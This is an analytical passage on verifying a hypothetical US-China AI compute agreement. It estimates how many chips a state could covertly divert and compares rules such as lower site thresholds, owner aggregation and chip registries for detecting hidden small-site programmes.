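All of these calculations assume a developer that already has its chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, considers how many chips a state could hide. The project is a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and the scenario describes an agreement the group would like to see between the United States and China. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect.

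A supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement takes effect, that both governments act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. It covers what China would hold on the first day and excludes the chance of detection afterwards.

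In the scenario, the world total is about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median was about 1.5 million when the scenario came out. The running example uses 16,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 0.008 per cent of the total. Even the low end of the range would be enough for 12 programmes of that size.

A diversion of that size would be much harder to hide in small sites. At 16 chips each, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would fill about 94,000 sites. With p at only 0.01 per cent, inspectors would find about nine sites a year on average, and would almost certainly find at least one. A state with that many chips would probably prefer fewer, larger sites, which other detection methods are better at finding.

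Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and manufacturers' customer records would help investigators trace the others. Alexander helped write the scenario, so his account is not independent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says that about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare.

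Public data don't support such high figures yet. Epoch AI has traced 78 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest to be traceable too, but estimate that about a million chips, or 5 per cent, would still be missing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. If the 20.2 million chips averaged one H100-equivalent each, that would be around 3 per cent of the world total, more than twice the upper end of the AI 2040 range. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and a cooperating Chinese government could locate them. But if it chose to hide some, American investigators would have to notice the gap in their own records. In *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, Larsen (2026) writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects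 and remain very uncertain.

The AI Futures Project can accept a hidden project because its AI 2040 agreement allows declared AI systems to keep improving. In the scenario, about half of the world's computing goes into AI research and development, and a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents has a two-hundredth as much. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The MIRI draft would stop declared progress, so any secret progress would put the cheater ahead. The same project would be a much more serious threat there, and a detection threshold that is good enough for the AI 2040 agreement may be far too high for the MIRI draft.

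Most critics of the scenario concentrate on its assumptions about research and politics:

- In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argues that researchers who can still share ideas will probably discover a method efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Others reply that most progress in algorithms has depended on large amounts of computing, and that the plan does restrict dangerous research.
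- Another participant in that discussion points out that if both governments knew of such a method, each could run it secretly and the agreement might not survive.
- Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's political premise to a fairy tale and calls its measures against cheating "pretty far-out".

Some readers think the danger is exaggerated because they doubt that a government frightened enough to sign such an agreement would risk cheating. One of them also expects that espionage would probably expose a project with 100,000 chips. The group replies that each government would still gain power by building a more capable system than its rival, however much it feared AI in general.

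The objection about efficient methods applies most directly to small sites. Alexander makes a version of it himself, writing that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, an agreement between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered machines. In the detection formula, n would then be very small. With three sites and p at 0.5 per cent, inspectors would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of finding at least one in a year. The number of sites therefore helps inspectors only as long as dangerous research needs many of them.

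### Four rules for small sites

The rules that could apply to the example programme differ in what they count.

| Rule | What it catches | Who bears the burden | The programme with 1,000 sites of 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower site threshold, for example 8 H100-equivalents | any undeclared group above the new size, whatever it is doing | universities and small firms with one or two servers | every site becomes a violation, but inspectors still have to find it |
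| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | groups with a lot of memory for their speed | probably few owners beyond those already covered | no effect, because no site exceeds the limit |
| Aggregation by owner or network | small groups that together exceed the threshold | firms with many small installations, and cloud providers | 1,000 times the threshold, if investigators can show the link |
| Chip registry | chips missing from their recorded location | manufacturers, sellers and every registered owner | 16,000 missing chips, if all of them were registered |

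Lowering the site threshold would mostly make violations easier to prove. At present, a site can lawfully have 16 H100s. With a threshold of 8, an undeclared group of 16 would itself be a violation, and an inspector would not need to show what the agents were doing or who else was involved. In the calculation above with p at 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding a provable violation in a year would rise from 10 to 63 per cent.

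Registration could also make the sites easier to find. Suppose 95,000 of the country's 100,000 lawful owners registered and inspectors had a list of all premises with AI chips. That would leave 6,000 unregistered premises, 1,000 of them covert. If inspectors chose their 20 inspections from these, they would have about a 97 per cent chance of reaching at least one covert site. No such list exists, and making one would require much better sales records than governments have now.

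The developer could respond by using smaller sites. Each would then have at most 640 GB of H100 memory, too little for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, and inspectors would have twice as many sites they might find. But each reduction in the threshold also covers more lawful owners. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, which many university departments and small companies could afford, and their share of the paperwork would be large relative to the risk they pose.

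Aggregation addresses compute structuring most directly. The MIRI draft already adds up chips that work together over a network. Investigators would struggle to apply that rule to agents that exchange only a few reports, because they would have to show that the sites were sharing a workload. They would not need to show this if the rule added up all the chips that one owner controls. Two sites of 16 chips with the same owner would then exceed the threshold even if they never exchanged data. A retailer or hospital group with small AI servers in many branches would also have to register, although it could file one list for all of them.

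Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips, though. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of the computing it used. An aggregation rule would have to count rented and borrowed chips as well as owned ones, by combining providers' customer records with the ownership data. Front companies could still hide who was using the chips.

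A chip registry doesn't depend on what the sites have in common. Rahman favours one that checks chips' locations by timing their replies to known servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres from the server. This shows roughly where a chip is, but not which building it is in. If many chips stopped answering, the authorities would be alerted to a possible programme before anyone had found a site.

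A developer who took all 16,000 chips in the example from registered stock would have to explain their absence or falsify the records. But none of the chips would appear in the registry if they came from the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate would still be untraced. Most chips already in use cannot be given reliable location checks, and Rahman notes that distributed training can mix old and new chip types. He expects this gap to last for the useful life of the hardware now installed.
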